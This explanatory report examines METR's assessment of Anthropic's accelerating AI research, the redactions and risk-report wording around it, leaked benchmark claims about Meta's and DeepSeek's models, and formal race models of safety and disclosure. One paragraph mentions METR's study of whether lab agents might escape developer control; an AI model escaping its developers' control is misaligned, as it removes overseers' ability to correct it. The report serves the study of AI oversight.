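METR employees, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, METR also lists metrics from two stages of training, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model.

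Anthropic could refuse individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also worked only from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. An evaluator who runs a model can read its run records, look for shortcuts and repeat a surprising result. METR had to start from Anthropic's own scores, mostly on benchmarks Anthropic had built. METR's assessment is therefore a much better check on how Anthropic interpreted its data than on the data themselves.

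METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR reached any conclusion. Anthropic estimates that about 6% of its research computing went to safety in one week of July, but that figure remains unchecked.

METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR's dependence on companies for access is harder to fix. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access.

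Anthropic has conflicting interests in reporting faster AI progress. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report, note that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may welcome faster progress. Evidence of acceleration also supports the call that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in September for the industry to slow down. But that evidence could bring the company closer to a threshold in its own safety policy.

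### What METR measured

In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong post with redrawn versions of METR's graph, uses a current trend of 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15.

METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which let METR include models the company never released. Anthropic's earlier estimate, published with one of its Haiku models, was about 1.7. The new estimate is 1.9, and Mowshowitz attributes the increase to the newer internal models.

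The data from public models alone would also fit a single large jump at Mythos Preview, with progress otherwise continuing at the old pace. The unreleased models make a jump alone unlikely, but dprkay finds that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well. That slope would add about 25 points over the next year, compared with 29 for a slope 1.9 times the old one. The graph may also contain fewer independent observations than it appears, because two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones, and dprkay suspects that they are variants of the same underlying models.

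The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and, more importantly, the assumption about how difficulty varies among a benchmark's tasks. A small gain in ability is enough to solve many of the hardest tasks if they are similarly difficult, but the same rise in scores takes a much larger gain if their difficulty varies widely. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about this variation, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

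An estimate of 1.1 would mean that progress had hardly sped up. The benchmark scores therefore suggest that progress sped up but can't establish that its rate doubled, and more scores of the same kind wouldn't show which assumption is right.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the rivals' scores misleading. A simpler possibility is that Anthropic fell behind and then improved faster than the industry while it caught up. METR itself lists an unusually slow period before October 2025 as a reason its estimate could be too high.

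An index can also accelerate for reasons unrelated to automated research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several curves to four measures of progress and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures, including the index and METR's time horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration. The apparent cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. *General capability* dates that acceleration to 2024, so METR's comparison period probably includes much of it already. But another new training method could have had a similar effect in late 2025, and it is impossible to tell from a curve alone whether the cause was a new method or AI speeding up the research.

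### What METR judged

METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. This estimate is close to the measured 1.9, but it is a judgement based partly on evidence Anthropic withheld. METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3, and Brinsa reports that the team was not unanimous.

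"Well-specified" means a program or a language model can grade the result. METR found in its time-horizon studies that models are weaker at tasks that need judgement, so progress on such tasks may not have doubled. One such task is choosing which experiment to run, which matters a great deal for AI research.

METR also guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. That percentage applies only to the increase in pace, not to all of the research. If the pace of progress has doubled, the increase equals the old pace, and 80% of it is 0.8 of the old pace. AI would then account for 40% of current progress, and without it Anthropic would still be moving 1.2 times as fast as before. With the same 80% share, AI would account for 18% of current progress if the pace had risen by a factor of 1.3, and 53% if it had tripled.

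METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI had become the main cause by October 2026.

In interviews, Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up was due to AI. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. METR reported that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described early signs that it might soon.

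Staff also answered informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging service, by adding emoji to a post. On average, they thought the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a number of this size is plausible. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the withheld evidence. Like Redwood Research, Cotra allows for the part that computing power plays in progress. The argument has three steps:

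- If training runs grow no faster than before, the methods for building models must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, because neither the size of the speed-up nor AI's share of it is certain.
- If labour and the computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better methods, and only labour grows, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in methods, or 4 to 9 times.
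- Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep up the new pace, AI has to help more and more, which raises the estimate to about 10 times.

Under Redwood's formula, which leaves out the third step, a 12-fold gain would make progress almost three times as fast as before, so either the staff overrate AI's help or harder problems are offsetting much of it. The agreement between Cotra's 10 and the staff's 12 is weak evidence for either number, because Cotra's estimate could be off by a large factor and people who vote by emoji can usually see their colleagues' votes.

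METR's findings therefore differ a good deal in how directly they follow from data:

| Finding | Basis |
|---|---|
| AECI scores rise 1.9 times as fast (1.5 to 2.8) | Measured, in the main analysis |
| Range of 1.1 to 2.9 | The same scores under other assumptions |
| 1.4 times with all developers' models | Measured, with a wider set of models |
| Training runs did not grow faster than before | Internal data on computing power |
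| Progress on well-specified tasks has about doubled (1.3 to 3) | Judgement, partly from withheld evidence |
| AI caused about 80% of the speed-up | Judgement, mostly from withheld evidence |

Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. If so, they are less likely to have found it just because they expected to, but the 80% figure is no easier to check.

### Two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

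Anthropic regularly publishes risk reports with a section on the danger that AI could automate research and speed up progress beyond anyone's control. METR has reviewed that section twice, and both times found problems that readers of the public report would have struggled to find themselves.

The first review appeared in May 2026 and covered the February report. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low, and had cited a survey of its own staff. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing of the questions could have affected the replies. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no, an error that can matter in a small survey.

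METR had reason to distrust such surveys. In its own survey of technical workers, respondents looking back to March 2025 estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable. METR's trial, running in the same months, found that experienced developers took 19% longer with AI. The groups and measures differed, but the contrast gives some reason to doubt people's estimates.

The review also found a gap in Anthropic's argument, which considered the risk from full automation of research but not the risk that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Anthropic planned changes to its report in response, and METR published a second version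 of the review that took them into account.

In the August report, Anthropic did address acceleration short of full automation, telling the public that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) relayed this to investors as meaning that the work was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

METR also read a private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

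The public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, and Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high gave the wording some support. But readers told only that the figure was below two could reasonably imagine 1.3 or 1.5. No measurement of this kind is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Chan and Huamani report that METR concluded the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Mowshowitz notes that in September Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, in the document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5. A speed-up of 1.97 is compatible with both statements, but the August one makes it sound smaller.

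The number two matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. According to Cotra, the threshold requires that overall progress is, or is about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and that the change is plausibly due to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed their early-warning threshold, which a reader of the public report would have had little reason to suspect.

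By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. The doubling METR found doesn't quite prove this, because the policy compares current progress with the fastest earlier rate, while METR compared it with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If that period was unusually slow for Anthropic, the ratio under the policy is smaller than two.

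These reviews depend on Anthropic's cooperation. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the August document with revealing a good deal that the company did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. Anthropic gave METR the private version, which contained the figures METR used to challenge the public wording.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's assessment without METR's agreement. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR says at the top of the assessment that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

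METR listed what it had seen but could not describe. Bot Mutiny summarises the list as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (getting better models from the same amount of computing), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found nothing that was clearly holding back further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind that finding too. Cotra adds that the reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up are missing.

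METR reports that Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep confidential details from speeding up its competitors' work. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, defended them on X. According to Brinsa, McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to move faster.

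This is a good reason to withhold some of the items. A rival that knew which training technique had saved the most computing would know what to try next, and if it knew where Anthropic had run into difficulties, it could avoid them. The argument is weaker for an overall rate of algorithmic progress, which reveals no technique. Such a number might still lead a rival to invest more in automated research, but METR's published conclusion that the pace has doubled could already do that.

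METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and told readers that they would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Withholding the evidence is a greater loss because the evidence is ambiguous. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but nobody outside the two organisations can check.

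Readers can check only one of the two main conclusions. METR could publish its graph of index scores, and within days dprkay had redrawn it with different sets of models and found another explanation that also fits. Nobody can check the 80% figure this way, and even Cotra, who had colleagues on the project, had to take it on trust.

Britain's House of Commons has not obtained the full report either. Liam Byrne, who chairs its business and science committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied a week later that the company broadly agreed with METR but could not give the committee the full report or the omitted information. White conceded that withholding this material makes METR's work hard to verify and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. White did not discuss whether members could read the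 material in confidence, which would reduce the risk of helping a rival. In the United States, Mowshowitz has urged Congress to subpoena the full report.

A company can also keep evidence from readers without redacting anything, so the number of redactions is a poor guide to how much readers are missing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the February report, found no redactions that Anthropic had asked it to comment on. Yet the February report relied heavily on internal tests of research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the staff survey, none of which the public could see in full. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to withhold this material.

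Outside assessments don't always lose this much. In early 2026, METR examined the risk that agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape their developers' control. METR could state in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, apart from cases it pointed out, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. A rival would presumably find information about how well a company controls its agents less useful than evidence of how to train a better model.

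## Press reports of internal tests, and how rivals use them

METR saw the evidence that Anthropic kept from the public, but readers of a leak usually see neither the evidence nor the name of the person describing it. In March 2026, newspapers reported that Meta's next AI model, code-named Avocado, had done worse than its rivals in internal tests. Meta released the model four weeks later, so outsiders could check the leaked ranking against independent results.

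### What the sources said about Avocado

The New York Times published its report on 12 March, citing three people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado*, they said that Avocado fell short of the leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in logical reasoning, programming and writing. Slashdot's *Meta Delays Rollout of New AI Model After Performance Concerns* (2026), which quotes the Times, adds that two of the three said Avocado had beaten Meta's previous model and Google's Gemini 2.5, but not Gemini 3.0. Meta had therefore moved the launch from March to May at the earliest, and its AI leaders had discussed temporarily licensing Gemini.

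Rajan, Nair and Paul of Reuters published a similar account the same day. One person familiar with the matter placed Avocado between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 and expected a launch in May or June. A Meta spokesperson told Reuters that the next model would be good but, more importantly, would "show the rapid trajectory we're on". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had said the same in January, so the reply did not confirm or deny anything about the tests.

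The second account adds less support than it seems to, because Reuters' source may have been one of the three people who spoke to the Times. Suppose a reader gives the ranking a 50% chance of being true, and thinks an insider is four times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. One insider's report raises the probability to 80%, and a second, independent report raises it to 94%. If the same person spoke to both outlets, the probability stays at 80%. The same applies if several people had read one internal summary. Their agreement would be good evidence that the summary existed, but wouldn't make the underlying tests more reliable.

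A person "familiar with the matter" may have run the tests or only heard about them in a meeting. None of these accounts includes a benchmark, a score, a harness or the version of Avocado that Meta tested. The reporting also doesn't show why the sources talked. They may have wanted to embarrass the model's makers, lower expectations before the launch, or correct an overly favourable impression of it.

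An earlier leaked memo was more positive. The Decoder's *Meta's internal memo signals AI comeback after rocky year* reports that a Meta product manager called Avocado the company's most capable base model, meaning a model that has finished only the first phase of training. According to the memo, Avocado could already compete with leading finished models in knowledge, visual perception and languages other than English. The memo and the March reports could both be accurate, because they covered different skills at different stages of training.

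### How the ranking held up

Meta released Avocado on 8 April under the name Muse Spark. Epoch AI includes the model in its capability index. *Muse Spark* (2026) reports results from tests that Artificial Analysis ran with early access from Meta. The second column below gives 90% intervals in brackets, and some of the scores in the third column come from *Life After Llama*, an article on the launch.

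| Model | Epoch AI's index | Artificial Analysis's index |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta's previous model) | 133.0 (128.5–135.0) | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 144.6 (142.6–147.3) | – |
| Muse Spark | 152.6 (150.7–156.6) | 52 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 (151.3–155.1) | 48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 (152.5–157.1) | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 (153.3–156.6) | 53 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 (154.6–158.4) | 57 |

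Muse Spark clearly beats Llama 4 and Gemini 2.5, as the sources had said. Its position relative to Gemini 3 is less clear. It trails by half a point on Epoch AI's index, where the two intervals overlap almost completely, and leads by four points on Artificial Analysis' index. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 48 on the latter dates from January, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*, so the comparison holds only if Artificial Analysis used the same version of its index in April. Artificial Analysis revises the index, and by July its *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) listed the original Muse Spark at 43.

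The leaked ranking, "between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3", was also vague. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro are 8.4 points apart on Epoch AI's index. The best models have gained about 14 points a year on that index, so the range covers about seven months of progress. Muse Spark scored at the very top of the range, so a reader who assumed it was in the middle would have underrated it by nearly four points, or about three months of progress.

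The sources were right about programming. On Artificial Analysis's coding index, Muse Spark scored 47, behind GPT-5.4 (57), Gemini 3.1 Pro (56) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (51). Meta acknowledged a coding gap, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026). The gap in reasoning was smaller, with Muse Spark scoring 39.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, against 41.6% for GPT-5.4 and 44.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither benchmark has a separate writing score, so that part of the leak remains unchecked.

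But the leak left out what the model did well, so anyone who relied on the March reports alone would have expected a model that was worse at everything. Artificial Analysis ranked it second among all the models it had tested on images, which agrees with the earlier memo's claim about visual perception. Fortune (2026) reported that in Meta's launch results, the model scored 42.8% on HealthBench Hard, a test of health questions, and beat every rival.

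The sources correctly said that Meta would miss its March target, but they expected a release in May or later, and Meta released the model in early April. They may have reported the plan accurately before Meta changed it. It is also impossible to tell whether they slightly underrated the model. Meta may have improved Avocado in the four weeks between the report and the release, or its internal tests may have put more weight on coding than the public indexes do.

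Share prices can't settle such questions. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) reports that Meta's shares rose 6% on the day of the release. Price changes after a launch or a leak show what investors believe, and most investors know less about the tests than the people who leaked the results.

### A screenshot with exact scores

Before DeepSeek released its V4 model in April, a screenshot of what looked like V4's benchmark scores spread on X. AI Insight Log's *DeepSeek V4 Benchmark Leak Fuels Talk of a New Coding King* reports that the post listed V4 at 83.7% on SWE-bench Verified, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 (80.9%) and GPT-5.2 (80.0%). These figures were far more precise than the newspaper reports about Avocado, but the evidence behind them was much weaker.

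A score of 99.4% on AIME, an American school mathematics contest, is possible if the developer averaged several attempts, as developers often do, although sceptics called it mathematically impossible. The contest has 15 questions, so a single attempt can score 93.3% or 100% but nothing in between. Over twelve attempts, however, 179 correct answers out of 180 gives 99.4%. The coding score of 83.7% is also impossible in a single run, because each of the 500 tasks is worth 0.2 percentage points. But the screenshot's 80.9% for Opus 4.5 isn't a multiple of 0.2 either, and it matches the best score published at the time. An odd decimal is a reason to ask how many attempts went into a score, but it doesn't prove that someone invented it.

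Asking who could have run the test is a better check. The leak also included scores on the hardest tier of Epoch AI's FrontierMath, but Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, said V4 had not been evaluated on it. AI Insight Log adds that only OpenAI and DeepSeek's team had access to the problems, which almost certainly garbles what Sevilla said. According to Our World in Data, Epoch AI runs the test itself, and OpenAI is the only developer with access to any of the secret problems. DeepSeek therefore couldn't have produced the scores alone, and Epoch AI would know if it had tested the model.

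A false FrontierMath score removes the reason to believe the coding score, though it doesn't prove that the coding score was false too. DeepSeek later reported 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified for V4 Pro, according to figures collected by SemiAnalysis, and CAISI measured 74%. DeepSeek's own number put V4 Pro just behind Opus 4.5, while the earlier 83.7% had put it almost three points ahead. Still, 83.7% and 80.6% are close enough that a different version or set-up could explain the difference. Readers who checked only whether the coding score was plausible would therefore have accepted it.

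| Check | Avocado | DeepSeek V4 screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| Who passed it on | Named reporters, citing unnamed insiders | A post on X |
| Could the source have known? | Yes, if they worked on or near the model | Not the FrontierMath scores |
| Test and settings | Neither named | Benchmarks named, but no settings |
| Likely selection | Weak areas reported, strong ones left out | Only impressive scores |
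| Response from those who knew | Meta did not dispute the ranking | Epoch AI's director denied that a test had taken place |
| Results after release | Right about coding, close to a tie with Gemini 3 | DeepSeek's own coding score three points lower |

### Google's response to Anthropic's coding tools

The Information, a technology news site, reported in April 2026 that Google DeepMind had formed a team to improve Gemini at programming. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, Google did so partly because its researchers thought Anthropic's coding tools were better. Sebastian Borgeaud, who had led the first phase of Gemini's training, runs the team. It works on long tasks, such as writing software from scratch, for which a model has to read many files and work out what the user wants.

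Google co-founder Sergey Brin and Koray Kavukcuoglu, then DeepMind's chief technology officer, were directly involved. Sherwood News quotes a memo in which Brin told staff that they "must urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution". According to Capital Brief, Google also emphasized models trained on its own code more. heise's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models* reports that Google can't release those models because they contain trade secrets. But they can help Google build better models for the public.

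News outlets reported the team, its leader and the memo as facts, citing unnamed sources, but the claim that Google formed the team because of Anthropic is partly an inference. Sherwood News describes the goal as an AI system that can improve itself, which a company might want regardless of who was ahead. A memo meant to hurry people along may also exaggerate the gap between the companies, and none of these reports gives a test result to check it against.

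Public results from the same month support Brin's wording better than a general claim that Gemini was worse at code. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored five points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Artificial Analysis's coding index, but it scored 1320 to Sonnet's 1648 on the firm's version of GDPval's professional tasks. Gemini could evidently solve coding problems, but it did worse on long pieces of work. Google's researchers were also comparing whole tools, including the harness, and may have noticed differences in daily use that a coding index did not capture.

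In July, half a dozen current and former DeepMind employees spoke to Axios for *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*. One said "We're behind", and another said Google hadn't made agentic coding a priority while it was defending its search business against ChatGPT. Google disputed that low morale had caused shortfalls in its models, and pointed to its low staff turnover and that week's launches. It did not address the comparison with Anthropic. People who have left a company or are unhappy there may be more willing to talk to reporters than those who think things are going well, so these interviews can't show what most DeepMind employees believed.

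It is too early to say whether the team succeeded. In October, Gemini 4 Argon trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by 19 points on the second version of FrontierCode, but nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the team.

### How developers test one another's models

Google's researchers could form their view without a leak because Anthropic sells its coding tools. AI developers learn most of what they know about their rivals by using and benchmarking their products. They also read the system cards that rivals publish with new models, which describe tests of the models' abilities and safety.

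A company can easily test a rival's model badly. Meta warns in its account of the Muse Spark tests that its tools and instructions may not suit other companies' models, which may therefore score below their best. On a benchmark that requires models to point to a place on a screen, Meta left out Grok 4.2's result because it suspected that the model was giving positions in a different format. Publishing the raw score might have made Grok look much worse at reading screens than it was.

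Differences like this can remain even when a company tries to be fair. On one science benchmark, Meta ran Gemini's Deep Think mode once per question through its website, but averaged eight attempts for its own model. This made Gemini's score depend more on chance, but didn't lower it on average. Meta also repaired the tests for five of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks. Those five tasks can change a score by up to one percentage point, so another company running the same model in the same harness might get a different result.

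At a launch, the developer also chooses which rival models to compare its own with. When Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 in July, Fortune (2026) noted that the company didn't compare it with the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the same day, so Meta could hardly have tested it in time. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had been out for a month, and it is eight points ahead of Muse Spark 1.1 on Epoch AI's index, a gap equal to about seven months of progress at the recent rate.

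Independent indexes avoid this kind of selection, though not entirely. Epoch AI combines its own tests and public leaderboards with scores that developers report, and acknowledges that developers may choose flattering ones. It requires at least four benchmark results for each model. It separately compared developers' scores with its own on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Google had reported 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Epoch AI measured 84.8%, while Mistral's reported score for one of its models was 2.7 points lower than Epoch AI's. Chance could explain both differences. This is mildly reassuring about one multiple-choice test, but developers have much more room to adjust the set-up in agent benchmarks.

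Developers can also cooperate. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and both published the results that August. Each relaxed some of the safeguards around its models for the other's tests, which an ordinary customer can't ask for. The tests covered behaviour such as flattering users and helping with misuse. They didn't compare the companies' coding agents, and a company has less reason to help a competitor do that.

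### Where a rival's access ends

A developer can limit such testing through its terms of service, which commonly forbid customers from using a model to build a competing one. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms, but said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. That exception is hard to police, because the answers a company collects in a test can also serve as training data.

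The number of conversations is one way to tell copying a rival's model from testing it. Gwern's *'DeepSeek' directory*, a list of links, includes a 2026 Anthropic post about what Anthropic calls distillation attacks, in which a developer trains a model on a rival's answers. According to the listing, the post concerns more than 16 million conversations through over 24,000 fake accounts, and names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Ten full runs of SWE-bench Verified take only 5,000 conversations. A strict usage limit could therefore stop most copying while still allowing a fair test, but a ban on competitors would stop both.

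Rivals may lack the access they need to test a model, whatever its terms allow. In April, Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to a handful of technology companies, according to Axios. Meta released Muse Spark about a day later. Anyone could chat with it, but Meta offered no public API, which would have let software send the model thousands of questions automatically. Artificial Analysis could run a full set of tests because Meta had given it early access. A rival without early access had to type in questions by hand or wait.

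Press reports are most useful to a rival before a release, when it can't yet test the model. Even then, the Avocado leak offered little. It gave competitors four weeks' notice of a ranking that covered seven months of progress, and no report describes a competitor changing its plans because of it. The news that Meta's leaders had considered licensing Gemini may have mattered more, since it suggested how they rated their own model. But Google would presumably have learned of Meta's interest directly if the talks had gone further.

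## What race models say about revealing capability

Economists and political scientists have used formal models to study whether news of each other's capability makes rivals more or less careful. A single case such as the Avocado leak can't show how rivals generally react. In the models, the answer depends on how close the rivals are, how much the outcome depends on luck, and whether they can react to each other during the race.

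### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out one of the simplest models. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the highest score wins. When µ is large, differences in capability matter more than anything a team can gain by skipping precautions.

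The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A safe AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

The researchers look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. With two teams, the winner's safety level, capped at 1, is:

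| What the teams know | Winner's safety level |
|---|---|
| No capabilities | µ / 2e |
| Their own capability | x / (1 + e) |
| Both capabilities | gap / e |

The last formula comes from the second team's choice. If the leader picks safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety below s − gap. Winning would be worth slightly less than s − gap to the second team, and losing would be worth (1 − e)s. It prefers to lose as long as s is no more than gap / e, so that is the highest safety the leader can choose and still win.

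### A wide gap and a narrow one

Suppose µ = 1, e = 0.5, the leader's capability is 0.9, and its rival's is 0.5, so the gap is 0.4. When both teams know these capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, which leaves a 20% risk of disaster. To win, the rival would have to cut its safety level below 0.4, which would make its expected payoff lower than the 0.4 it can get by losing.

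If the rival's capability is 0.85, the gap is only 0.05. The leader's safety level falls to 0.1, and the risk rises to 90%.

| What the teams know | Risk with a wide gap | Risk with a narrow gap |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 40% | 40% |
| Both capabilities | 20% | 90% |

A leader that knows only its own capability takes the same precautions in both races. Revealing the teams' capabilities halves the risk in the first race and more than doubles it in the second. Teams that know nothing about any team's capability take full precautions here, because the added risk from cutting safety would cancel out the better chance of winning.

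Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for the average risk over all the capabilities that chance might produce. They yield these results:

| Setting | No capabilities known | Own known | All known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

According to the paper's abstract, danger increases the more teams know. In this model, ignorance of all capabilities is the safest state, but the first and third rows show that a team that already knows its own capability can become more careful when it learns its rivals'. In 2013, the researchers thought AI teams were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Developers now have internal metrics, so the practical choice is between the last two columns, and which of them is safer in the model depends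 on µ and e.

The third row is closer to AI development, which has more than two serious competitors. Extra teams reduce the average gap between first and second place, from a third of µ with two teams to a sixth with five. But more teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and µ is large enough, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

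### When luck can decide the race

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They keep the same pay-offs but limit the race to two states, and the state with the higher score wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m = 1 and a 73% chance when m = 10. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues.

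More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety is more likely to win the race. Decisiveness also changes the effect of making capabilities public. In the main example, with µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, doing so lowers the risk when decisiveness (m) is below about 6 and raises it above that. Two states that know they are equally capable have the most to gain from a small cut in safety, but that gain shrinks quickly as luck matters more, so both become much more careful. States that know only their own capability adjust more slowly.

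Disclosure may add little danger even in a decisive race. For the same µ and enmity, the formulas without luck give a risk of just under 50% whether capabilities are private or public.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with Cold War cases. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing missiles, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly. When it learned in 1961 that its estimates were wrong, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The United States also sped up after the Soviet Union, a close rival, publicly demonstrated its capability by launching the satellite Sputnik.

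These cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they don't test it. The missile race is better evidence about false claims than about secrecy, because the Soviet Union encouraged the error.

### Rivals that can change course

In both models, each side chooses its safety level once. But AI developers can speed up or slow down in response to one another, which gives information another use. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that set their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. The firms race if the danger is low, can hold each other to a safe pace if it is high enough, and may do either at intermediate levels.

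Restraint is stable only if neither firm expects to gain much by breaking it. If a firm can see its rival speeding up, it can respond at once, so the rival gains little. But if new capability stays hidden until a firm deploys it, that firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The longer capability stays hidden, the harder restraint is to sustain. AI developers create this kind of delay when they use unreleased models internally.

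Earlier in 2026, the same economists found that faster information can also do harm. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops developing can't start again, and its rival learns of the stop only after a delay. If the delay is long, both firms may race until disaster because neither expects the other to respond in time. But a shorter delay can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first, if firms are only moderately confident that their rival is rational. Cutting the delay further makes stopping worthwhile again.

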